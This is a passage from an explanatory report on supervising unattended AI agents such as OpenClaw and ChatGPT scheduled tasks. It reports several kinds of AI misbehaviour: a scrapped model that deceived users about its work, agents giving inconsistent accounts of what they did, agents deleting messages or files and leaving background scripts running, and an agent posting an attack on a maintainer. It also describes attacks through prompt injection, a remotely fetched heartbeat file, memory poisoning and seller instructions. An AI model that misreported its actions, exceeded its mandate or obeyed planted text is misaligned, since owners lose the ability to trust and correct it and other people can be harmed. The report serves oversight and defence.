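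They also argue that no fixed rule can solve the whole problem. Suppose an email says the owner's manager has approved a refund, and the agent has no way to check. If the agent acts on such emails with probability *a*, it acts on a share *a* of the false ones and ignores a share 1 − *a* of the true ones. An agent that ignores 95% of the false claims must therefore ignore 95% of the true claims that look the same. The argument no longer applies once the agent can check, for example by looking for the approval in the owner's sent mail or by asking the owner, though asking may mean waiting until morning.

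A low failure rate on ordinary emails is also weak evidence that an agent can resist determined attackers. In another of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly replied to only 0.67% of the original emails, but it replied in 96.7% of the scenarios after a second model had revised the emails in response to failures.

### Moltbook's remote heartbeat

Some owners let a website instruct their agents. Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, opened on 27 January 2026. Three days later, when its home page listed 32,912 agents, Willison (2026) reproduced its joining instructions in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. They required the agent to add a task to HEARTBEAT.md, its checklist for regular wakeups. The task was to fetch a file from Moltbook's site and follow it if at least four hours had passed since the last check.

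Whoever controlled that file could therefore give new instructions to every agent that had joined this way, within hours and without contacting their owners. Willison hoped that the site's owner would never abuse this and that nobody would break into the site. An attacker who broke in wouldn't have needed to trick the model, because following the file's instructions was already on the agent's checklist. Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* adds that OpenClaw couldn't verify which instructions came from the agent's owner and which came from outside.

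Remote OpenClaw copied another version of the joining text that shortens the interval to 30 minutes, which allows up to 48 checks a day instead of six. The worry about a break-in was reasonable. AI Hackers mentions a report by the security company Wiz that Moltbook had exposed private messages and access tokens, though this doesn't show that anyone changed the heartbeat file.

Once on the site, agents also read what other agents and people had posted. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that 18.4% of 39,026 posts contained language that could prompt an agent to act. This broad measure could include helpful guides as well as traps. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) classed 12.8% of 370,737 posts from the first 12 days as adversarial. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), some posts tried to make agents install outside files or misuse their credentials, and two apparent spam campaigns on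 31 January produced 7,179 posts. A few days later, Moltbook added a test to verify agents. None of these counts measures how many agents obeyed the posts.

People can also give an agent work without attacking it, simply by commenting on its posts. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers woke their own agents about every 20 minutes with a checklist that included replying to any comments on the agents' posts. Anyone who commented could therefore expect the agent to reply during its next run.

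OpenClaw no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md, but an owner could put the same "fetch and follow" instruction in any scheduled job. The owner would be safer saving a copy of the remote instructions and reading each new version before the agent uses it. They would lose automatic updates and have to do some of the work the agent was meant to save.

### What the agent keeps

Outside text does more lasting damage if the agent saves it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with false information instead of hidden instructions. They built a private copy of Moltbook, where OpenClaw agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 read posts during heartbeats. The posts recommended unsafe software versions or risky financial products, or cited papers that don't exist. The heartbeats ran in the owner's main conversation, so what the agent read could affect its later answers to the owner.

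The agents saved the false claims to long-term memory only when the user asked them to save something. After a casual request to note anything interesting, they saved the claim in 26.7% of cases. After an explicit request to review the session and save useful findings, they saved it in 91.1%, and gave misleading advice in a new session in 75.6%. The user never had to see the post, so an owner who asked the agent to remember a useful day's work could unknowingly have it save a stranger's false claim.

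These conditions favoured the attacker because the researchers directed the agent to the false post. When the post was one of 20 in a feed, the explicit request led to misleading advice in only 17.8% of cases. The tests also used the 24 January 2026 version of OpenClaw, and the developers have since changed how heartbeats work. But the regular check that OpenClaw now creates during setup still uses the main conversation, so this route of attack remains.

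Letting the agent search the web when it gave advice reduced the 75.6% to 42.2%. A sceptical personality also helped. When the user asked for advice immediately after the heartbeat, the false post misled the sceptical agent 16.7% of the time and a bold one 61.1%. A sceptical agent might also reject a good deal of sound advice, but Zhang and colleagues counted only how often false claims misled the agents. They suggest running heartbeats in a separate context and recording the source of each memory, but didn't test either.

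*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that spread because each agent that adopts them passes them on, partly by writing them into memory and configuration files. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and a brief warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune. Agents with no task of their own were more susceptible, which is a reason to be cautious about waking an agent just to look for something to do.

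### Harmless settings, harmful runs

Files can lead an agent to do harm even if no outsider has touched them. In *CONTRA* (July 2026), Nöther, Singla and Radanovic looked for settings that seem innocent but have this effect. They took the 473 most downloaded skills from ClawHub, a public collection of add-on instructions for OpenClaw agents, and listed 1,590 harmful actions that an agent might take with them. A search program then rewrote the agent's files, trying up to 125 configurations. The program was not allowed to request the harmful action or use manipulation.

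The agent, running the open model Gemma 4 31B with simulated tools, carried out 39.2% of the harmful actions under at least one configuration. A separate model classified 91.8% of the successful configurations as benign. In a smaller test of five open models, the success rate ranged from 32.5% to 75.3%. These figures measure how often a persistent search can find a bad combination. An ordinary owner is much less likely to stumble on one.

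Nöther and colleagues found that agents were more likely to do harm during heartbeats than when a user gave them a task, because they rarely asked the user for confirmation. In one case, a stated preference for tidiness and for acting without asking, together with a recurring clean-up task, led an agent to delete Slack messages in bulk. Of the successful configurations, 68.7% included a change to the heartbeat file, but that share alone doesn't prove that heartbeats are more dangerous, since the search may have changed that file often.

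On a subset of 100 skills, hidden instructions in tool results produced 7.8% of the harmful actions, while the configuration search produced 38.2%. The researchers conclude that a badly configured agent is a greater risk than one under attack. The comparison is at most weak evidence for this, because a more persistent attacker might have produced more harmful actions.

They tested no defences, but compared their results with two existing scans of the same skills. VirusTotal flagged 15% of the skills and OpenClaw's own scan flagged 38%, while the search found a harmful configuration for 80%. The scans look for malicious content in the skill itself, so they can't detect a problem that arises only when the skill is combined with the owner's settings.

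### Advice that serves the seller

Approval gates protect owners only if owners can trust the proposals they are asked to approve. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues examined whether a company could use its own product information to steer an assistant that makes unprompted suggestions. The company could only add instructions to the material about its own product. It knew nothing about the user and couldn't change the assistant's permissions or the facts about the products.

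Each test offered three products that all met the user's basic requirements. GPT-5 was the assistant, and six language model setups, including GPT-5 itself, played the users, who made the final choice. The researchers ran 144 tests for each combination of user model, environment and condition.

| Test environment | Chose the company's product, ordinary information | Chose it, with added instructions |
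|---|---|---|
| PARE, the simulated phone | 9.5% | 86.9% |
| TGL, which first decides whether to wake the assistant | 15.9% | 62.8% |
| ProPerSim, which retrieves memories of the user | 27.0% | 60.6% |

Five other assistant models were also vulnerable. On the simulated phone, for example, the average rate rose from 33.8% to 61.7%.

The assistant was most persuasive when it connected the product to the user's needs. With GPT-5 as both assistant and user on the simulated phone, instructions to promote the product raised its share from 11.8% to 43.8%. Adding instructions to relate the product to the user's circumstances raised the share to 79.9%, while adding only offers of further help lowered it to 34.0%. The private information that made the product appealing came from the assistant, so the company never saw it.

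In 25 longer conversations about matters such as joining an event or giving a testimonial, full agreement rose from two cases (8%) to six (24%). The assistant sometimes tried again after the user refused.

All these users were simulated, and Wang and colleagues tested no defences, so the results don't show how often real people would agree or what drawbacks protection would have. Still, an owner who wakes up to a well-argued proposal and a single button to approve it has little reason to suspect that a seller shaped the argument. Seeing the rejected alternatives alongside the proposal would help, but it would make the message longer.

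## How can an owner find out what was done, and stop it?

After an unattended run, the owner has to work out what the assistant did from whatever record the software kept. They also need that record to know what to stop, because without it they can't tell which of several jobs sent an email or which instruction led to it.

### What a record should contain

The owner needs to know what woke the agent, which mandate it relied on, what it read, what it did, what it decided not to do, and whether anyone told the owner. Suppose the agent accepted the Thursday invitation by email at 3 a.m. on Wednesday 2 December 2026, and the owner had never asked for a reply. A full record might look like this:

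| Item | Entry | Source of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Wakeup | Half-hourly check, due at 03:00, started at 03:00:04 | The scheduler |
| Mandate | The owner's instruction of 4 November, "Manage my inbox", and the agent's own note of 13 November, "Accept Anna's invitations" | Stored instructions with their dates and authors, plus the agent's statement of which ones it relied on |
| What it read | Anna's invitation, Thursday's calendar and two emails from the owner to Anna, but no earlier conversation with the owner | The harness |
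| What it did | Sent Anna "Thursday at ten works for me" at 03:01:10 (with the email's identification number) and added the meeting to the calendar | The mail and calendar tools |
| What it decided not to do | Left a client's complaint unanswered because the mandate didn't clearly cover refunds, and didn't wake the owner because the matter wasn't urgent | The agent |
| Whether the owner heard | No message at night, summary sent at 08:00 and opened at 08:40 | The messaging service |

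The dates and authors in the mandate entry show that "Accept Anna's invitations" was the agent's guess. Without them, the owner might mistake the note for an instruction they had given and forgotten.

The list of what the agent read helps explain a mistake. If the owner's complaint about the Thursday group isn't on the list, the owner should add the complaint to the job's instructions. If it is on the list, the agent ignored or misjudged it, and the owner has more reason to require approval.

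A record of what an agent decided not to do only has to cover the items it looked at, because the full list of things it didn't do would be endless. "Eleven emails opened, one answered, ten left" is enough to start with, as long as the owner can see which ten. This entry is easy to leave out, but the owner can't find the information anywhere else, because an ignored complaint leaves nothing in the sent folder.

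The last column separates observations from claims. The mail tool can confirm that an email was sent, but the reason for leaving the complaint alone can come only from the agent, and it may be wrong.

### OpenClaw before and after the change

In mid-2026, OpenClaw would have left little of this in plain view after a heartbeat. It created task records for work that ran separately from the main conversation, such as isolated scheduled jobs, but not for heartbeats. An owner who searched the task records for the 3 a.m. acceptance would have found the night's isolated jobs but not the heartbeat that sent it. The chat view hid heartbeat prompts and any reply that contained only the quiet marker. Delivery was off by default, so no message would have reached the owner's phone either.

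Turns that don't appear in the chat window may still be recorded. According to OpenClaw, the underlying session transcript "can still contain those turns", so an owner who knew about the transcript could check it. Most people would probably look only at the chat window, see nothing, and conclude that the agent had done nothing.

Owners could make heartbeats more visible. One setting made OpenClaw send a short acknowledgement even when the agent had nothing to report, adding up to 48 messages a day at the default interval. The acknowledgement showed that a run had ended with nothing to report, but not what the agent had done during it. Another setting delivered the model's reasoning as a separate message.

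OpenClaw also gave a reason when it skipped a heartbeat, such as an empty checklist or no tasks due. This was useful because owners could easily switch heartbeats off by accident. Someone who set the active hours from 08:00 to 08:00, expecting this to mean all day, got no heartbeats. Giving one agent its own heartbeat settings stopped the heartbeats of every agent without its own settings. In both cases the owner would have noticed only silence, just as with a healthy agent that had nothing to report.

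The automation jobs that replaced heartbeats have better records. According to OpenClaw's November 2026 documentation, each job has its own run history, and an upgraded heartbeat keeps its existing history. The agent can record a meaningful outcome without sending a message. OpenClaw still counts a broken run as a failure, so the owner is less likely to mistake a broken job for one with nothing to report. The owner can list every job, including disabled ones, and inspect each by its identifier.

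However, the agent still decides which outcomes are meaningful. If it treats accepting meetings as routine, it might record that nothing needed attention. The run history would then show a successful run at 3 a.m., and the owner would have to open the full transcript to find the email.

Notification can also fail separately from the action. Heartbeats that have since been upgraded used to skip a run if there was nowhere to send its message. Under the new system the job runs anyway, and OpenClaw handles the undelivered message as it would for any other job. The agent could therefore accept the invitation but fail to tell the owner, so a single entry of "completed" or "failed" can't describe the whole run.

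### ChatGPT's tasks and dots

ChatGPT's Scheduled page lists a user's current tasks. Users can review results and schedules there, and pause, resume, edit or delete each task. They can also choose to get notifications by push message, email or both.

A result is what the run produced for the owner, and it may leave out much of what the assistant did. "I confirmed Thursday's meeting" is a good result, but the owner can't tell from it whether ChatGPT checked the calendar or opened six unrelated emails.

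Keeping a long-term copy is harder for private users than for companies. OpenAI lets Enterprise customers retrieve scheduled tasks from their workspace through its Compliance API, but leaves those tasks out of the data that people with personal accounts can export. A Plus subscriber who downloads their data to investigate an unwanted email therefore won't find the task there.

Deleting a task does not delete the conversation attached to it, so results that ChatGPT posted there should stay readable. Deleting the conversation pauses the task but may remove the owner's best record of what the task did. An owner who wants to stop a task and find out what went wrong should therefore pause or delete the task and keep the conversation.

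The Compliance API also doesn't cover the links people use to share a task, or the saved copy of the instructions behind each link. If an employee shares a badly worded task with ten colleagues, the company may see eleven tasks but not how the wording spread.

OpenAI promises on its safety page that owners of dots can "follow the work", and on its help page it tells them to review what the dot produces. The new activity view helps an owner who looks while the dot is working. An owner who was asleep also needs to see finished runs, and it is unclear how far back the view goes or whether it includes research that ended without a notification. Owners can ask the dot to write an account of each night's work, but this relies on the dot to report on itself.

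### Whose action was it?

An agent that uses the owner's login acts under the owner's name. If the agent sends Anna an acceptance, she sees it as coming from the owner, and it appears in the sent folder among emails the owner typed. A month later, the owner may not remember whether they or the agent accepted. It is even harder to tell if the owner has connected two agents to the account or shares it with a human secretary.

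If the harness saves the identification number of each email it sends, the owner can check the sent folder against the run history. If an email has no matching run, either the owner sent it or the agent sent it without a proper record. The time it was sent will often show which, since the owner is unlikely to have answered an invitation at 3 a.m.

If the agent has a separate account, the check is unnecessary for anything it sends from there. Anna would see that the assistant wrote to her, and the owner could close the assistant's account without changing their own password. The email addresses that OpenAI plans for dots should help in the same way. But people write to the owner's address, so the owner still has to forward mail or give the agent some access to the main account. Some recipients will also take a message from an assistant less seriously, or write back to ask whether the owner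 agrees.

Separate accounts do less to protect other people. MJ Rathbun, the agent that published a post attacking a matplotlib maintainer, had its own accounts, so everyone could see which account had published the post but not who was running the agent. At Meta, the forum post was labeled as AI-written, and a colleague still followed its advice.

Owners who run open-source agents can also track an agent's model use separately by giving it its own API key, the secret code that software presents when it calls a model. OpenAI explains in its advice on account security that customers can track usage by key and create separate keys for different projects. The owner can then compare the key's usage with the agent's run history. Model calls at 3 a.m. with no run in the history would mean that something ran unrecorded. The agent doesn't write the usage figures, so they provide a separate check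 on the history, though they can't show what the agent did.

### Asking the agent why

Asking the agent is the easiest way to fill a gap in the record, but the answer comes from a new agent turn and may be wrong. If the 3 a.m. job ran in an isolated session, the model may now have no information about that run. It might still reply that it accepted because the owner usually accepts Anna's invitations, which sounds reasonable even if the run never looked at an earlier invitation. A log of the agent's tool calls would show the error immediately.

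Ash, an OpenClaw agent in the two-week laboratory study, gave two different explanations, minutes apart, for the same missing emails. Its owner could not have learned from either explanation alone whether the schedule or the mail program had failed.

Models can also misreport their actions more seriously. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*. Dots use GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes as much better aligned. It is reassuring that OpenAI didn't release the worse model, but the case shows that a company can train a capable agent whose reports owners shouldn't trust. Owners can't practically test a new model for this fault without a separate log to compare with its reports.

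Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted is better evidence of why it acted than an explanation it gives after a complaint, because the complaint can't have influenced the earlier reasoning. OpenClaw can include available reasoning with a job's result if the owner turns on that setting. The reasoning may still leave out something that affected the model's choice, and it gives the owner more to read.

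### More runs than anyone can read

If each record takes 30 seconds to read, an owner would need 2.8 hours a week to review a check that runs every half hour, or 336 times a week. An owner who reached ChatGPT's limit of 720 event-triggered runs a day would need six hours a day.

A daily digest gives the owner less to read, but a hostile email can lead the model writing the digest to leave out an urgent message, as in the prompt-injection competition. An ordinary program can reduce this risk by building the digest from the tool log. The program lists every email sent, meeting accepted and file deleted, and the model adds only short descriptions. This digest is duller than one the model writes freely, and it needs to group similar actions so that sixty archived newsletters take up one line.

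Owners can also read only the runs that changed something. If 20 of the week's 336 runs did so, reading them takes ten minutes. This is probably the best use of an owner's time, because it covers everything that reached another person. But it misses failures to act, such as a complaint the agent read and ignored.

Sampling can catch some of those. Suppose the owner opens 20 of the remaining 316 quiet runs at random. If only one of the 316 contains a mistake, the owner has about a 6% chance of opening it. If a tenth of them contain the same mistake, the chance of opening at least one is almost 90%. Sampling will therefore probably reveal a habit, such as filing complaints as newsletters, but it will probably miss a single misfiled complaint, even one that could lose the owner a client. For senders that important, a rule that always alerts the owner is safer.

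None of this helps if the agent can alter the log. An agent with unrestricted command-line access may be able to change or delete files on the same computer, including its own records. It could do so without intending to hide anything. For example, an agent asked to free disk space could reasonably delete last month's logs because they seem to be the least useful files there.

The harness can guard against this by copying each tool call to a separate store, where the harness can add entries but the agent can't change or remove them. This creates a privacy problem, because a complete log duplicates the owner's mail, including what other people wrote in confidence, and its entries are hard to delete even when someone has a good reason to ask. Keeping times, recipients and identification numbers instead of full texts avoids much of the problem, although the owner then has to go back to the mailbox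 to see what an email said. Even a log that nobody can edit covers only what passes through the harness, so the background scripts that Ash left running would appear in it only once, when Ash started them.

### How people who build their own agents supervise them

*A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, November 2026) examines both the software and the people who live with it. The researchers read the code, prompts and documentation of 12 open-source projects without running them. Four were AI companions, which developers present as friends, partners or characters. Four were assistants, including OpenClaw, one was both a companion and an assistant, and three were add-on components. The researchers chose the 12 from 93 suitable projects for their contrasts, so the proportions among them are weak evidence about agents in general.

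The study also included interviews with ten people who had built or modified their own AI companion. All were women aged 19 to 37, recruited on one social media platform, and nine regarded their agents as romantic partners. They are an unusual group to compare with someone who wants help with email, but the companions and assistants in the study worked in the same basic way, with timers that wake the model, stored memory and unrequested messages. Six of the ten had never programmed before.

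The code showed that some limits are enforced and others are only advisory, and that users can't tell which from talking to the agent. The program code of Sentient, an assistant, holds back notifications during quiet hours. GAIA, another assistant, instructs the model to end a mistakenly triggered background run without notifying the user, but no code enforces this. An add-on called dylan-heartbeat sends whatever the model writes to the user's phone unless the reply contains a marker for taking no action.

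An unwanted message at 3 a.m. calls for a different repair in Sentient, GAIA and dylan-heartbeat. In Sentient, the developers' checks missed a case. In GAIA, the model didn't follow an instruction, and rewording it may not help much. In dylan-heartbeat, the software may be working as its developer intended. Feng and colleagues suggest that products should show users which behaviours the code enforces, which the prompt only requests, and which are defaults. These labels might help an owner more than a longer log, because they would show in advance which limits could fail.

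The handling of refusals varied just as much. When a user of the companion N.E.K.O turns down a game, the program waits longer before the next invitation. In the assistant Leon, a model judges whether the user's reply was a refusal, so it could misread "maybe later". GAIA's prompt includes an instruction not to repeat an offer the user has declined. The companion Miru adds the user's reaction to its notes on their relationship, and the researchers found no code that displays this to the user. Depending on the assistant, an owner who says "no more meetings with that group" could get a pause, a rule, a request the model may overlook, or a vague impression that the owner dislikes meetings.

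Some agents also rewrite their memory while the user is away. Sentient merges duplicate records and resolves contradictions when the user is idle. OpenClaw has an optional "dreaming" job that turns recent material into lasting memory without notifying the user. Each edit may be sensible, but the agent then behaves differently and the user isn't told why. This is a good reason to include memory changes in the record of what an agent did.

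dylan-heartbeat does keep something that most logs lack, a diary of the times the agent chose not to send a message. The model writes the diary, however, so it is closer to the agent's later explanations than to a log.

The interviews suggest that firm limits often come after an accident. One participant restricted her agent to reading after it changed files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection. Another had to confirm purchases, such as takeaway orders, but otherwise let her agent act freely and reviewed its activity afterwards. A third asked her agent to delete and revise a forum post that had revealed her occupation. After that, it usually consulted her as they had agreed, but apparently nothing in the software enforced this. A fourth got tired of correcting the same mistakes and used the agent less.

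Participants who understood the timers still saw the agent's choices as its own. One had mentioned in passing a school she regretted not attending, and the agent looked up the school's website after a scheduled wakeup. She said she had programmed the wakeup, but "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment". Feng and colleagues warn that this view can blur responsibility, because the action looks like the agent's decision alone when developers, owners and the model all contributed to it. The same could happen with an inbox. An owner might naturally write to Anna, "My assistant accepted by mistake", which leaves out who gave the assistant permission to accept.

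Several participants chose not to read everything their agents wrote. The woman whose agent had looked up the school also connected it to email so that it could write to pen pals without her seeing the letters. The researchers accept such choices but argue that records about the user and actions that affect anyone outside the relationship should always stay open to inspection and correction. The pen-pal letters would count as such actions, since real people received them. Almost everything an inbox assistant does concerns the owner or a correspondent, so the principle covers nearly all of it. Owners can still use the principle to set a sensible reading order, with sent messages and saved notes about people before the agent's working notes.

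### Stopping a job, an instruction or a connection

An owner can tell an agent to stop in the chat, but like GAIA's prompt, that message works only if the next run receives it and the model follows it. A job that starts in a fresh session tomorrow night may not receive it. Software controls are more reliable, though each stops less than an owner might assume.

| What the owner does | What it stops | What may continue |
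|---|---|---|
| Pauses or deletes a ChatGPT task | Later runs of that task | Other tasks, and copies that other people saved from a shared link |
| Pauses a dot | The dot's work | Ordinary ChatGPT tasks |
| Disables or removes an OpenClaw job | Later runs of that job | Other jobs, and runs that start when a background command finishes |
| Deletes an instruction from a job's notes | The job's use of those notes | Copies of the instruction in memory or in other jobs |
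| Disconnects a mail account | New reading and sending through that connection | Work with emails the assistant has already stored |
| Deletes the agent's API key | Model calls with that key | Background scripts, and calls with any other key |

Pausing a schedule may also fail to stop a run that has already started, and none of the controls on this list can recall a sent email.

In OpenClaw, deleting the regular check is permanent. An older command for switching off heartbeats still exists, but it now affects only the jobs that replaced them, so every other scheduled job will still run. When a background command finishes, the run it triggers has what OpenClaw calls "current authority", which presumably means that it can't use a permission the owner has since withdrawn.

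Instructions are harder to remove than jobs because they tend to exist in several places. An owner who learned to steer OpenClaw through HEARTBEAT.md might create that file again after the upgrade and write "stop accepting meetings" in it. OpenClaw will keep the file and report where it is, but won't read it, and the job will keep running from its own notes. The right method is to edit those notes. The owner can specify which revision they are changing, so an edit based on an old version doesn't silently overwrite something the agent has added since.

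Telling an agent to "forget that" does not always delete the information either. Feng and colleagues found that GAIA and the companion pulse keep outdated facts alongside the current ones. Leon marks a record as deleted and permanently removes it only after a set period. Ombre-Brain, a memory add-on, moves faded memories to an archive. Keeping old records is useful because a user may want to undo a deletion or check what the agent believed last month. But an owner who withdraws a mandate should test whether the agent still acts on it, for example by sending the kind of email that used to trigger the action.

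Disconnecting an account is the strongest step for most people, because it works even if they can't find the job responsible. It doesn't always stop everything, though. Instinct sent a summary after a tester had disconnected her email. Disconnecting also stops useful work, so someone who wants to keep their morning summary would do better to limit the agent to read-only access, as the woman with the damaged files did.

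If an agent is sending wrong emails, the owner should withdraw its access to the mail account before looking for the cause. Once the emails have stopped, disabling the job is better than removing it, because its instructions and notes stay available while the owner works out what happened.

### A review routine

The following routine takes a few minutes on most days and perhaps half an hour once a month. It is short because few owners will keep up one that takes hours.

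1. Each morning, read the list of emails sent, meetings accepted and items deleted overnight, starting with anything that reached another person. Then answer the requests for approval, since a waiting request may be holding up other work.
2. Once a week, compare the sent folder with the run history and open a few quiet runs at random. Check that every job ran when it should have.
3. At the same time, read what the agent has saved in its notes and memory. Delete guesses, and put a date on any instruction that will stop being true.
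4. Once a month, list all jobs, including disabled ones and any that the product created by itself. Delete those that no longer seem worth setting up, and disconnect accounts that no remaining job needs.
5. After a mistake, cut off the access that allowed it, disable the job, save the record and write to anyone affected. Before turning the job back on, add a limit that the software enforces, such as read-only access or approval before sending, and don't rely on a reworded instruction alone.
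6. The day after stopping a job, look at the run history and the sent folder again to make sure that it has stopped.
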